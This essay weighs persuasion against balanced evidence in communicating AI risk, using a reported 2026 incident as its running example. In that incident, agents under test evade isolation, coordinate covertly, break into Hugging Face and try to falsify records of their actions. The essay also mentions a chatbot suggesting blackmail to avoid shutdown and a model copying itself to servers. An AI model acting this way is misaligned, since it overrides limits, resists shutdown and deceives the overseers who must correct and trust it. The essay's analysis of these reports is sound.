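# Should Communication About AI Risk Persuade or Present the Facts?

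## What it means to persuade, to inform and to sound like marketing

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers, campaigners, journalists and some AI companies try to tell the public about it, but they disagree about how. Some design their messages to win people over, some set out the evidence and leave the conclusion to the audience, and some say bluntly what they fear and why. Public health officials have a similar dispute, because persuading people to quit smoking is a different task from telling them exactly what smoking does. Unlike the harms of smoking, the worst outcomes from AI haven't happened, experts differ widely on how likely they are, and some of the best-known warnings come from firms that sell the technology.

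### One event in three tellings

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skill of AI agents when the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps by itself, running commands as it goes. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs the attack in detail from the agents' messages and records. The three texts below are illustrations, not quotations, and take their facts from that account.

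> *Illustration: campaign copy.* Seven hundred AI agents broke into a company this summer. No human told them to. OpenAI had sealed each one off from the others, but they found a way to talk, swapped more than 70,000 messages and files, and went in together. That was a test. What happens when it isn't? Tell your representative that no one should build stronger AI until someone can control it.

> *This is an example of a blunt statement of belief.* I think AI companies are on course to lose control of what they build, and I think this attack is the best evidence so far. The agents recognised that breaking into Hugging Face was outside the job OpenAI had given them, and they did it anyway. Many also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. I expect stronger agents to be better at both. I may be wrong about how soon that becomes a disaster, but I want the companies to stop until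 they know how to prevent it.

> *This is an example of a balanced summary of the evidence.* In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's servers. Outside investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had test tasks with no permitted solution, and they seem to have been looking mainly for information about the software that would score them. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report, and they had so many records to review that they had to rely on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

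All three versions fit the published findings. The campaign copy leaves out the broken tasks and every limit of the investigation, and it ends with a request. The blunt statement contains both facts and a forecast, but the speaker presents the forecast as their own and admits where it could fail. The balanced summary makes no request, but it is the longest and the one that the fewest people would finish. It also omits that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds, which is arguably the most worrying finding. Writing a balanced summary takes judgement about what to include, and people can dispute that judgement too.

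Real texts about the break-in come close to these types. The website *The Hugging Face Incident* opens with a countdown: 1,200 agents broke out, 700 hacked a company ("If they were human, it'd have been multiple felonies"), 20 wondered whether it was wrong, 3 considered warning humans, and 0 did. Cotra (2026) writes bluntly in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the known misbehaviour of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is one of the three investigators who wrote the METR report, but she put this judgement in a separate post, marked it as her personal view, and listed five things she had got wrong before she saw the records. Her example shows that one person can both report the facts and give a blunt judgement, and can tell readers which she is doing.

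### Five words that people run together

Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, defines persuading as trying to lead an audience to a particular belief, decision or action, and choosing reasons that support it. Informing means presenting an accurate and balanced picture of the evidence as the communicator sees it. Someone who informs must also select what to include, but does so by what the recipient would find relevant given the recipient's own values. In one of Brown's examples, a doctor talks at length about a technology's virtues and hardly mentions its downsides, so the patient leaves with a lopsided picture even if everything the doctor said was true.

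Many ethicists define persuasion more favorably than Brown does, as influence through reasons, and contrast it with manipulation and coercion. That makes persuasion nearly harmless by definition. Brown objects that most of what people ordinarily call persuasive, including the doctor, gives reasons and slants them at the same time. But her definition may be too strict, because it makes distortion part of persuasion. Someone who wants an audience to accept a well-supported conclusion could choose reasons honestly and slant them very little.

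How much persuading differs from informing depends on the evidence. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* (Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues, 2022) treats both as reasonable goals that sometimes conflict. The benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines so clearly outweigh the harms that an honest summary is largely persuasive on its own. For some women, the benefits and harms of breast cancer screening are more closely balanced, so a leaflet meant to raise attendance looks quite different from one meant to help a woman decide. The paper adds that uncertainty weakens the case for persuading people, while a grave risk, especially one that falls on others, strengthens it. AI risk is very uncertain and, if real, very grave for everyone, so these criteria point in opposite directions and can't settle alone whether to persuade.

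Engagement measures whether people notice a message, keep paying attention to it, share it or act on it. A message can get a lot of engagement without leaving anyone better informed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the Hugging Face incident as the rise of three successive "AI civilisations", with secret messages and self-sacrifice, and the retelling went viral. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, called this a clever move because it brought him visibility, and described the framing as anthropomorphic.

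Advocacy is open persuasion on behalf of a cause or a policy, like the request to a representative in the campaign copy above. Marketing is persuasion on behalf of a product or an organisation, by someone who gains when the audience buys, invests or joins. The distinction is blurry in practice. Brown describes an enthusiasm in public health for "social marketing", which uses marketing techniques for purposes other than selling a product. A campaigner who uses them to warn about AI risk may also sound like a company. When readers say that a warning "sounds like marketing", they are guessing at the writer's aim, usually from only the style and the name of the source.

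### Aim, style and truth

That guess often goes wrong, because the aim of a text, its style and the truth of its content vary independently.

A text can be dry in style and still be marketing. Fugh-Berman's *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (2010) examined some 1,500 documents disclosed in litigation and found that drug companies had used dozens of ghostwritten reviews and commentaries in medical journals to promote hormone therapy for menopause. Wyeth used such articles to make the risk of breast cancer seem smaller. Doctors would have read this promotion in the sober format of a journal article. The headlines about the break-in are a milder example. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post that shares its title with the website, compared OpenAI's headline, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident", with the BBC's, in which OpenAI's AI "went rogue".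 OpenAI's wording is flatter, but it presents the company whose agents carried out the attack as a partner in the clean-up. The BBC's wording is also open to dispute. A source quoted in Scientific American insisted that the agent had "not gone rogue" and had simply cheated at what OpenAI asked of it.

A friendly text can explain without pushing. Further down, the same website that opens with the countdown compares the test to thousands of bright high school students, each with a lockpick and a safe to open, about a thousand of whom discover that their locks are stuck shut. The comparison is chatty, and it includes the fact the countdown omits, that many of the agents had impossible tasks.

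Whether a message is accurate is also a separate question from the motive behind it. In the school analogy, some of the students go to the principal's house for the answer key, and early news reports likewise said that the agents were trying to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. Cotra had made the same mistake before she investigated, and no one needed a bad motive to make it. Oxman and colleagues show that well-meant messages can be inaccurate too, using the flu drugs Relenza and Tamiflu as an example. One US agency made the manufacturers state on the label that the drugs had not been proven to reduce complications. Another, whose job is to protect public health, was free to claim that they reduced complications and saved lives.

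True statements can also mislead in combination. Brown gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The benefit is stated in relative terms and the harm in absolute terms. If 4 in every 1,000 untreated patients would have a heart attack, the drug would spare 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, the same as the risk of liver injury.

A writer could play a similar trick with the number 700 in the campaign copy. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, so the attackers were a few per cent of them at most. Yet of the 533 agents that had been using the main message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. A writer could use the first percentage to calm readers or the second to alarm them, and a fact-checker would pass either.

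### Noticed, understood, believed

A message works only if people notice it, understand it and believe it. If a share *n* of the audience notices it, a share *u* of those people understand it, and a share *b* of those who understand it believe it, then it works on *n × u × b* of the audience.

In a hypothetical example, a plain summary goes out to 10,000 people. If 5% notice it, 60% of those understand it and 70% of those believe it, it convinces 210 people. A livelier version is just as clear and 20% notice it, but it sounds like marketing, so only 30% of those who understand it believe it. It still convinces more people, 360. If only 15% believed it, it would convince 180, fewer than the plain summary. Because the livelier version gets four times the attention, it convinces more people as long as belief stays above a quarter of its original level, which here is 17.5%. In general, if understanding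 stays the same, a change that increases attention convinces more people only if it multiplies attention by more than it divides belief.

This arithmetic makes the livelier version look somewhat better than it is, because it counts everyone who disbelieves the message as a zero. In the example with 30% belief, 840 people understood the livelier version and rejected it, compared with 90 for the plain summary. If some of them trust the next warning less, that hurts whoever issues it.

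Messages about the break-in failed in different ways. Cotra's line about takeover got noticed, but at least one reader thought she was predicting an AI takeover within six months. She had claimed that within six months agents would likely be able to set up a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company, which could later lead to takeover. She added an explanation to the post after readers asked questions. Other people understood the news but didn't believe it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that when its columnist posted about the agents' behaviour on the social network Bluesky, one user dismissed it as "basically a marketing pitch for their models". In *The first known runaway AI agent*, Alderson had the impression that most commenters suspected a stunt. He doubted that it was one, partly because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did. Replies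 on social media are a poor sample of the public, so neither account shows how common the suspicion was. They do show that some people were suspicious even about an event with a real victim, and companies warning about future dangers have less concrete evidence to offer.

### How the argument reached the public

For decades, mostly specialists discussed AI risk. The mathematician I. J. Good described a runaway "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the worry at book length in *Superintelligence* in 2014. People who argued at that length could expect patient readers and had little reason to think about headlines.

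In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement. The statement gave no argument, and its weight came from its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

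Mass communication followed in 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis, and advocacy groups paid YouTube creators to make videos about AI risk for their own audiences. By 2026 protesters were marching on the headquarters of major AI companies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the marchers wanted chief executives to declare formally that they would pause if everyone else did, and several executives had already said versions of this informally. With each step the audience grew and the messages had less room for reasons and caveats, which is why people who mostly agree about the danger now debate how to communicate it.

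There are three competing views of how to communicate about AI risk. The persuasion view is that communicators should design and test their messages to bring people to a belief or an action, while staying truthful. The evidence view is that they should set out what is known and unknown and leave the conclusion to the audience. Brown quotes a similar motto from the now-closed Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, "To inform, not persuade". The candour view is that communicators should say bluntly what they believe and why, without softening it for effect or pretending to be neutral.

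## The case for persuading people about AI risk

People who favour persuasion argue that a warning has no effect if nobody reads it. Governments usually act on a danger once enough voters demand it, and the AI industry already pays to influence those voters. Writers also cannot avoid influencing readers by trying to be neutral, because every text, even the balanced summary of the Hugging Face break-in, leaves things out and puts something first. Since writers have to choose what to emphasise anyway, supporters say they should choose deliberately and test what works.

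### Public demand and paid opposition

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out the political side of this argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. Their central term is salience, or how high the public ranks an issue among the problems it thinks important. Most people in surveys favour strong rules for AI, but they rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When salience is low, officials and organised interests mostly decide the policy, and in the United States they expect those groups to favour the industry. A campaign could therefore succeed by making AI a higher public priority, even if it changed nobody's mind about whether rules are a good idea.

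ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argues that most of the public and most decision-makers still don't know about the risk of extinction (ControlAI, 2026). But Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. If those polls are right, many people already worry about this but do nothing, so they may need a reason to give it higher priority more than they need to hear about it again.

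The opposition is well funded. Fortune (2025) reported on Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), an offshoot planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal regulation of AI in place of state laws. Some of the network's advertising barely touches on AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an ad that promoted a congressional candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior" and whose closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". On the persuasion view, if people worried about AI risk publish only balanced summaries, voters will mostly hear from the other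 side.

### Paying for an audience

In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that AI-risk groups had begun paying online video makers to reach the public. The videos on one group's own YouTube channel, ControlAI's, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. But its paid collaboration with a creator in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on Hank Green's science channel SciShow got 1.8 million.

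The paid collaboration drew about 200 times as much attention as ControlAI's own videos, so the share of viewers it convinced could be almost 200 times smaller and it would still convince more people. That margin explains why campaigners like the method. But the comparison overstates the method's value, because ControlAI's channel had almost no audience to begin with, and the group could have spent the same money on something else, such as briefing more lawmakers.

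Other groups have taken the same approach. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it launched a programme for AI-safety media in 2025, and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course for creators in the San Francisco Bay Area, required 60% of the content they made during the course to be about AI's effects on society, from automation at work to catastrophe. The fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views. That averages about 27,000 views each, which is probably a better guide to what a new campaign can expect than ControlAI's biggest successes.

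It is less clear how well viewers knew who had paid. The Inquirer calls ControlAI's videos paid or sponsored, but doesn't describe what appeared on screen. An anonymous critic who posts as corbin wrote that one Hank Green video credited ControlAI. This is weak evidence, but corbin has no wish to defend the group. The animation channel Rational Animations was more explicit about a different video. In a note published with the script, the channel disclosed the partnership and explained that ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had worked on the script and that ControlAI had given extensive feedback.

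That detail matters because a sponsor can buy a mention or can help write the argument. YouTube's *Watching videos with paid product placements, sponsorships and endorsements* similarly distinguishes sponsorships, which generally promote the sponsor without working its message into the video, from paid placements, in which the creator includes the message for money. A viewer who knows only that a group "sponsored" a video about AI risk can't tell which happened. Rijo (2026) reported in *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose* that YouTube would soon detect and label undisclosed deals automatically, so if campaigners are vague about payment, YouTube may disclose it.

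The campaigns have also given opponents something to attack. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, head of the non-profit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money from both camps had polarised the field and led policymakers to treat AI safety as a side to join or resist. If she is right, both sides can make sensible policy harder to reach even when each has a good reason to answer the other's advertising.

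### Leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues think that campaigners who win the public's attention shouldn't spend it on extinction, for three psychological reasons.

People avoid thoughts of their own death. According to terror management theory, a message that reminds people of death makes them defend their self-esteem and existing worldview, so they play down or reject the message. On this account, the starkness of a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets it noticed but also leads most people to dismiss it.

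People also misjudge exponential growth. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every four months. It grows 8-fold in one year and 512-fold in three. Someone who watched the first year and extended it in a straight line would expect only 22-fold growth after three years. A forecast based on the true curve would feel like science fiction to that person, even though the arithmetic is simple.

The last reason is that people engage more with information they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the films that help people picture one also make it seem like fiction. But parents can easily imagine losing a child. The paper cites Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero even after the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and rose only in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided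 in a chatbot.

The paper therefore advises campaigners to lead with jobs and children. In a survey of five countries, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In the authors' later test on 1,063 Americans, messages about jobs and children also did better than messages about extinction. The authors hope this concern will produce "policy demand". Parents angry about chatbots might win safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and regulators could then use the same powers on far more dangerous systems. The authors admit that campaigners might win only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

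They also admit that they took the psychology from other fields and haven't tested it on AI. One of their examples doesn't fit that psychology well. They say *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved public opinion because audiences knew about Hiroshima and many people still remembered the Second World War. That explains how viewers could relate the film to their own experience, but not why they didn't shut out a film that reminded them so forcefully of death. Appealing to worries about jobs may also be less effective than the survey suggests, because people in the focus groups often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the threat to politics.

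ControlAI does the opposite of what the paper recommends and talks about extinction "without mincing words". By its own count, more than 30,000 people in the US and UK used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers, and about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign. These results are consistent with the paper, because 30,000 people is fewer than one in 10,000 residents of the two countries, and a message could recruit that many without moving most of the public. Whether a campaign should lead with extinction may depend on whether it needs millions of mildly concerned voters or a few thousand people who will write letters. Even ControlAI adapts its language for politicians. The 110 or so British lawmakers in its coalition recognised superintelligence as a threat to national security, which is a more familiar idea than human extinction.

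### Sounding less strange

On online forums, some people who worry about AI risk advise each other to sound less weird. Newcomers often meet the subject through the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. Many dismiss the idea as absurd before they consider any argument for it. A speaker could instead start with an AI system that does what it was asked in a way nobody wanted, and move on to worse cases once the listener has accepted that one.

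A related proposal borrows a rule from sales, which is to stop selling once the customer has agreed. A speaker who only wants to convince someone that AI risk deserves serious attention needs only to point out that computers are fast, remember enormous amounts and already plan better than people in games such as chess. The speaker doesn't need to defend self-replicating nanotechnology or an AI that can talk anyone into anything. Each of those claims is harder to believe than the conclusion it is meant to support, so adding them gives the listener more reasons to reject the argument.

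Both proposals can help an audience understand what the speaker believes, but they can also distort the argument and leave the audience believing something else. Saying that chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide what happens to chimpanzees' forests, is clearer than talking about "asymmetric optimisation power" and makes the same point. But if a speaker who fears extinction says only that AI "might be hard to control and could be really dangerous", a listener may picture a chess robot that breaks a child's finger. The statement is true, but the speaker can predict that the listener will misunderstand it.

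Plain language can make the idea sound stranger, because jargon often hides how extreme the idea is. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, told the creators in Berkeley that he had learned to talk about the subject by telling strangers in bars and Ubers, "I think we might all die." The strangers usually wanted to hear more. People who chat with a researcher in a bar aren't a representative sample, but his experience suggests that jargon may put people off more than the claim does.

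### Views and beliefs

Audience figures are a poor measure of persuasion. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. If he changed only the title, the extra views show how well the word "murder" attracts clicks and don't measure whether the video convinced anyone.

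Hank Green hosted a sponsored video on AI risk that got 1.8 million views. He told the Inquirer that he wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions on AI, but that he himself leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Since hosting the video didn't settle the question for him, its view count can't show that it settled the question for his audience. Some campaigners haven't worked out what views are supposed to lead to. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, about another training camp for creators, called the organisers' explanation of how their work would have an effect "a bit nebulous".

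ControlAI's count of messages to lawmakers is a better measure, because writing to a politician takes more effort than clicking on a video. But it doesn't distinguish people the campaign convinced from those who were already worried and needed an easy way to act. This may not matter much to the case for persuasion, since lawmakers receive the messages either way.

### Leading with someone else's worry

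Suppose a campaigner thinks AI may kill everyone and that job losses are a real but much smaller problem. If she talks to a worried accountant only about jobs, everything she says can be true, and he will still be wrong about why she is campaigning. He may also support the wrong remedy, such as retraining schemes, which could soften job losses without stopping a company from losing control of a powerful system.

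A commenter on *RA x ControlAI video*, a forum post about the Rational Animations partnership, feared something worse, that ControlAI might end up "riling [viewers] up about deepfakes" because a deepfake ban would slow AI down, without admitting that this was the reason. Those viewers would later realise they had been used and would be harder to work with on AI risk. ControlAI's 2026 report puts extinction first, so the fear fits that report badly, but it applies to any campaign that picks its theme only because the theme tests well. The Gober ad is an example, since its funders care about AI policy but it presents Gober to voters as a fighter for Trump.

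Defenders of persuasion can reply that most people who fear extinction also care about jobs and children, and that starting with the listener's worries is ordinary good manners. The campaigner can tell the accountant about jobs first and then say what she herself fears most. That seems right, so the order of topics does little harm as long as she gets to her own fear.

Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to tell vivid stories of real harm "regardless of how common they may be" is harder to defend. They themselves explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a case like Adam Raine's can make such deaths seem more common than they are. A campaigner who follows this advice and says nothing about frequency is relying on that mistake. She could tell the same story and add how often such deaths happen, or admit that nobody knows.

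Some persuaders don't rely on other concerns about AI to make their case. *Videos covering AI news and politics* is a funding request from a creator who plans to explain the extinction threat plainly, acknowledge job loss as a real concern and avoid exaggerating issues like AI's water use "for rhetorical effect".

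## The case for presenting evidence and leaving the judgement to readers

A video creator who explains the extinction threat without exaggerating it still hopes that viewers will be worried. The evidence view holds that this hope shouldn't shape what the creator says, and that communicators succeed if people understand the evidence, whatever they conclude from it.

The clearest precedent is medicine, where patients often have a legal right to know the risks and benefits of a treatment. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) argue that civil servants likewise have a duty to tell the government the risks and benefits of policy options, and that voters need the same kind of information before a referendum.

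Facts alone can't settle whether a risk is worth taking, because people value different things. *Trust in numbers* (Spiegelhalter, 2017) describes a journalist who went through the statistics on breast screening and decided against it, while a friend with the same evidence decided in favour. Two people could agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about pausing its development, because one of them has a child with a disease that faster research might cure. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a woman who declines screening takes the risk herself, while a company that builds a dangerous AI system imposes it on everyone. But that is a reason to make decisions about AI publicly, and voters need accurate information as much as patients do.

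### Five rules, applied to AI risk

*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) turned this view into practical advice: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and inoculate readers against misinformation. Scientists often hear the opposite advice, which the research magazine Horizons describes as packaging their findings in a good story with catchy graphics and not worrying if it isn't completely correct. *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool* (Danopoulos, Aston and colleagues, 2025) later turned the rules into 25 questions for judging scientific papers that recommend policies. The questions give a good idea of what following the rules would require in a text on AI risk.

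A group that aims to inform rather than persuade would start by being open about its motives. If it wanted a pause in AI development, it would say so at the top. It would also resist the small adjustments that a Winton Centre researcher lists in Times Higher Education's *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?*, such as cutting an uncertainty because it "weakens the message". It could still report frightening facts, such as AI agents breaking into a real company, because Danopoulos and colleagues object to emotive language only when it rests on unsubstantiated statements. The campaign copy's question about the break-in, "What happens when it isn't?", would not meet this standard, because it invites readers to imagine a disaster without giving them evidence of how likely one is.

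A balanced text about pausing AI development would say what a pause might delay, such as medical research, and what would probably happen without one. Balance doesn't mean equal space for each side, because an article that interviews one researcher from each misleads its readers if nineteen in twenty think the danger deserves attention. The right balance is harder to judge for AI risk than for vaccines, because experts on AI disagree about how strong the evidence is.

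To communicate uncertainty, Danopoulos and colleagues suggest telling readers what is known, what isn't, what research could reveal more, what precautions people could take in the meantime, and that the advice may change. A writer who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe would therefore also say who estimated it, how, and how much other estimates differ.

A failure rate measured over a thousand test runs, a single striking laboratory demonstration and a theoretical argument can all support the claim that AI systems may resist control, but not equally well. Many texts about AI risk switch between these kinds of evidence without telling the reader.

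Inoculation means correcting a likely misunderstanding before readers form it. An article about the Hugging Face break-in could explain early that the agents didn't need to be conscious or hate anyone to do what they did, and that the attack doesn't show that extinction is months away. Writers have to correct errors that exaggerate the risk as well as errors that downplay it, because someone who only answers the people who think AI is harmless has gone back to persuading.

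### Deserving trust

In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says she thinks the aim should be trustworthiness rather than more trust. Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much, and they would have lost more money if they had trusted him more. An audience decides for itself whether to trust a communicator, but the communicator can work on being competent, honest and reliable.

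How much people trust a source can differ from how trustworthy it is. Spiegelhalter cites a survey of 1,500 British adults in which 59% completely or largely trusted university scientists as a source of medical research information, while only 32% trusted scientists in the drug industry. But regulators require the industry's scientists to fix their study designs and analyses in advance, which university scientists often don't have to do, and Spiegelhalter thinks the industry's analyses are arguably more trustworthy. The public may still be right to suspect the companies' motives, but someone who judged the two groups' statistics by how much the public trusts each group could easily choose the worse analysis.

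O'Neill adds that communicators must make themselves vulnerable by giving others usable evidence to check them with. Spiegelhalter explains in *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) that most people will take information on trust, but the few who know the subject should be able to check the working. A forecast that AI agents will be able to copy themselves onto outside servers by the end of 2027 can be proved wrong, unlike a claim that AI "could soon" be dangerous. Readers who see a few dated forecasts come true or fail will learn how much to rely on the next one.

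Being trustworthy doesn't guarantee that people will listen. O'Neill says in an interview, Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill*, that many people deserve trust but don't receive it, and that this is miserable. She also complains that systems meant to make professionals accountable distract midwives from their work by making them tick boxes. A list of 25 questions could have the same effect on writers, who might answer every question and still leave out what matters most.

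### Methods that favour the truth

The rationalist community, a loose network of people who write online about how to reason well, reached a similar view through a different argument. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander (2017) responded to an article recommending engaging documentaries for a public that resists facts. He objected that anyone can make a documentary. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company funded. If both hire good film-makers, both films will convince people.

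Alexander calls methods of persuasion that work equally well for true and false claims symmetric weapons. Reasoned debate is asymmetric, at least under good conditions, because the side that is right can find better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a film convinces 40% of its viewers whether or not its claim is true. Being convinced by the film gives a viewer no evidence about whether the claim is true. Suppose a debate, by contrast, convinces 40% of listeners if the claim is true and 20% if it's false. A listener who gave the claim an even chance beforehand and is convinced by the debate should then give it a two-in-three chance.

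The best argument for presenting evidence is probably that it still helps readers if the warnings about AI are wrong. If the fears are exaggerated, a well-tested persuasive campaign will spread the exaggeration as efficiently as it would have spread the truth. Readers who are given the evidence have some chance of noticing the mistake.

Alexander doesn't tell anyone to give up symmetric weapons while their opponents use them, but he thinks people who rely on them can only "win by coincidence", when they happen to have the better film-makers. His argument supports balanced reports less than it first seems to, because the debate he has in mind is between two people who chose to talk, respect each other and have no audience to impress. A report from experts to the public is still one-way, and he criticises the habit of treating disagreement as a problem of getting information across. He would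 prefer opponents to investigate together and publish only what both accept. People who worry about AI and people who are sceptical of those worries could do the same.

In 2019, some rationalists argued about whether to leave out a true point that would put listeners off. Suppose the danger from AI implies that stopping global warming would do less good than people think. Listeners who care deeply about the climate may respond by denying that AI is dangerous. One participant insisted that making the point harms only the speaker's own faction in a marketing war, not public discussion. On this view, leaving it out is what a salesperson would do to win loyal Pepsi drinkers over to Coke, and it deprives other listeners of information they could have used in their own thinking.

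Others replied that some powerful people don't respond rationally to arguments, and that putting them off the subject could be dangerous. One argued that speakers may hold back a point the audience would misunderstand, but shouldn't hold back a real drawback of their own policy to keep the audience from understanding it. By this standard, a campaigner may start by talking about jobs, but she shouldn't hide that the pause she wants could slow medical research.

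The critic of marketing also wrote that people who can't follow an argument didn't matter, because nobody was planning to make AI safe by lobbying Congress. That assumption no longer held by 2024, when someone replied that lobbying Congress was now part of the plan.

### A report without recommendations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most prominent example of this style on AI risk. It makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which belongs to a series that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Sander van der Linden, who helped write the five rules, was an informal reviewer, though that doesn't show that the report's writers adopted the rules.

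The chapter on loss of control shows how the style works. It defines the term as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and states that current systems lack the capabilities for this. It then goes through the abilities a system would need and gives evidence on both sides. In one laboratory study, for example, a model copied what it had been told was its own code to new servers. But models still couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The chapter concludes that there isn't enough evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would grow into a loss of control.

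They also grade the evidence. They call it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, while the evidence on risks from future systems comes from controlled experiments, modelling and theory. When they report that economists disagree about jobs, they explain that some expect AI to do nearly every task more cheaply than people and others don't. This gives readers an assumption to think about, which is more useful than knowing only that experts disagree.

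Even this report contains a little marketing. In his foreword, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired it, calls it the most rigorous assessment available but offers no comparison to support that. The report also aged quickly. It used evidence published before December 2025 and said researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of the worrying behaviour, in specific laboratory settings. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 fell short of the report's definition of loss of control, but officials who relied on the report that summer would have been badly out of date.

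### Where the evidence view is weakest

Critics say that no selection of facts is neutral. Kerr and colleagues rewrote official messages to fit the five rules and tested the new versions, and they acknowledge that they had to judge what to include. Bengio and colleagues made a bigger choice when they left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. They disclosed the change, but an official who reads only the new edition will get a narrower idea of what can go wrong with AI.

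Spiegelhalter accepts that numbers need interpretation. In 1834 the founders of what became the Royal Statistical Society resolved to exclude all opinions from its work, and its fellows immediately ignored the rule. He recommends putting interpretation in a clearly separate section. Writers can also reduce slant by giving both versions of a fact. When one study found that 10% of people carry a gene that protects against high blood pressure, a communications team announced instead that nine in ten carry a gene that raises the risk. A reader who sees both statements is much harder to sway. Neutrality is therefore a matter of degree, and writers still have reason to try for it.

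Balance can also hide how alarmed experts are. The safety report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair or any other contributor, so readers can't tell from its measured tone how worried any of them is. If many well-informed people are frightened, that is evidence too, and the best reply is to report it. Suppose eight of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and two put it at 50%. Readers learn almost nothing from "experts disagree", and none of the ten believes the average of 14%. A writer can give the whole spread in one sentence, and should also give the experts' reasons. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* (2025) warns that experts can have biases and conflicts of interest, and that their advice can mislead people who don't know what it is based on.

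A more serious problem is that restraint does harm if the danger is real and near. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. But a text can be careful about evidence and still tell people what to do. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* (2026) advises health authorities to keep statements of evidence separate from recommendations, and to say what would change the recommendation. A regulator could write that nobody knows whether AI agents will become harder to contain, advise companies to keep test systems off the internet in the meantime, and say which test results would make it drop that advice.

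Presenting evidence without arguing for a conclusion works for a regulator, who has the power to act on weak evidence. Campaigners usually need many supporters first, and a restrained text may attract fewer. If catastrophe is likely within a few years, restraint could lose them a policy that persuasion would have won. But persuasion could win a policy that does more harm than good if catastrophe is not likely that soon. The two sides disagree about how great the danger is, so each can justify its method by its own estimate.

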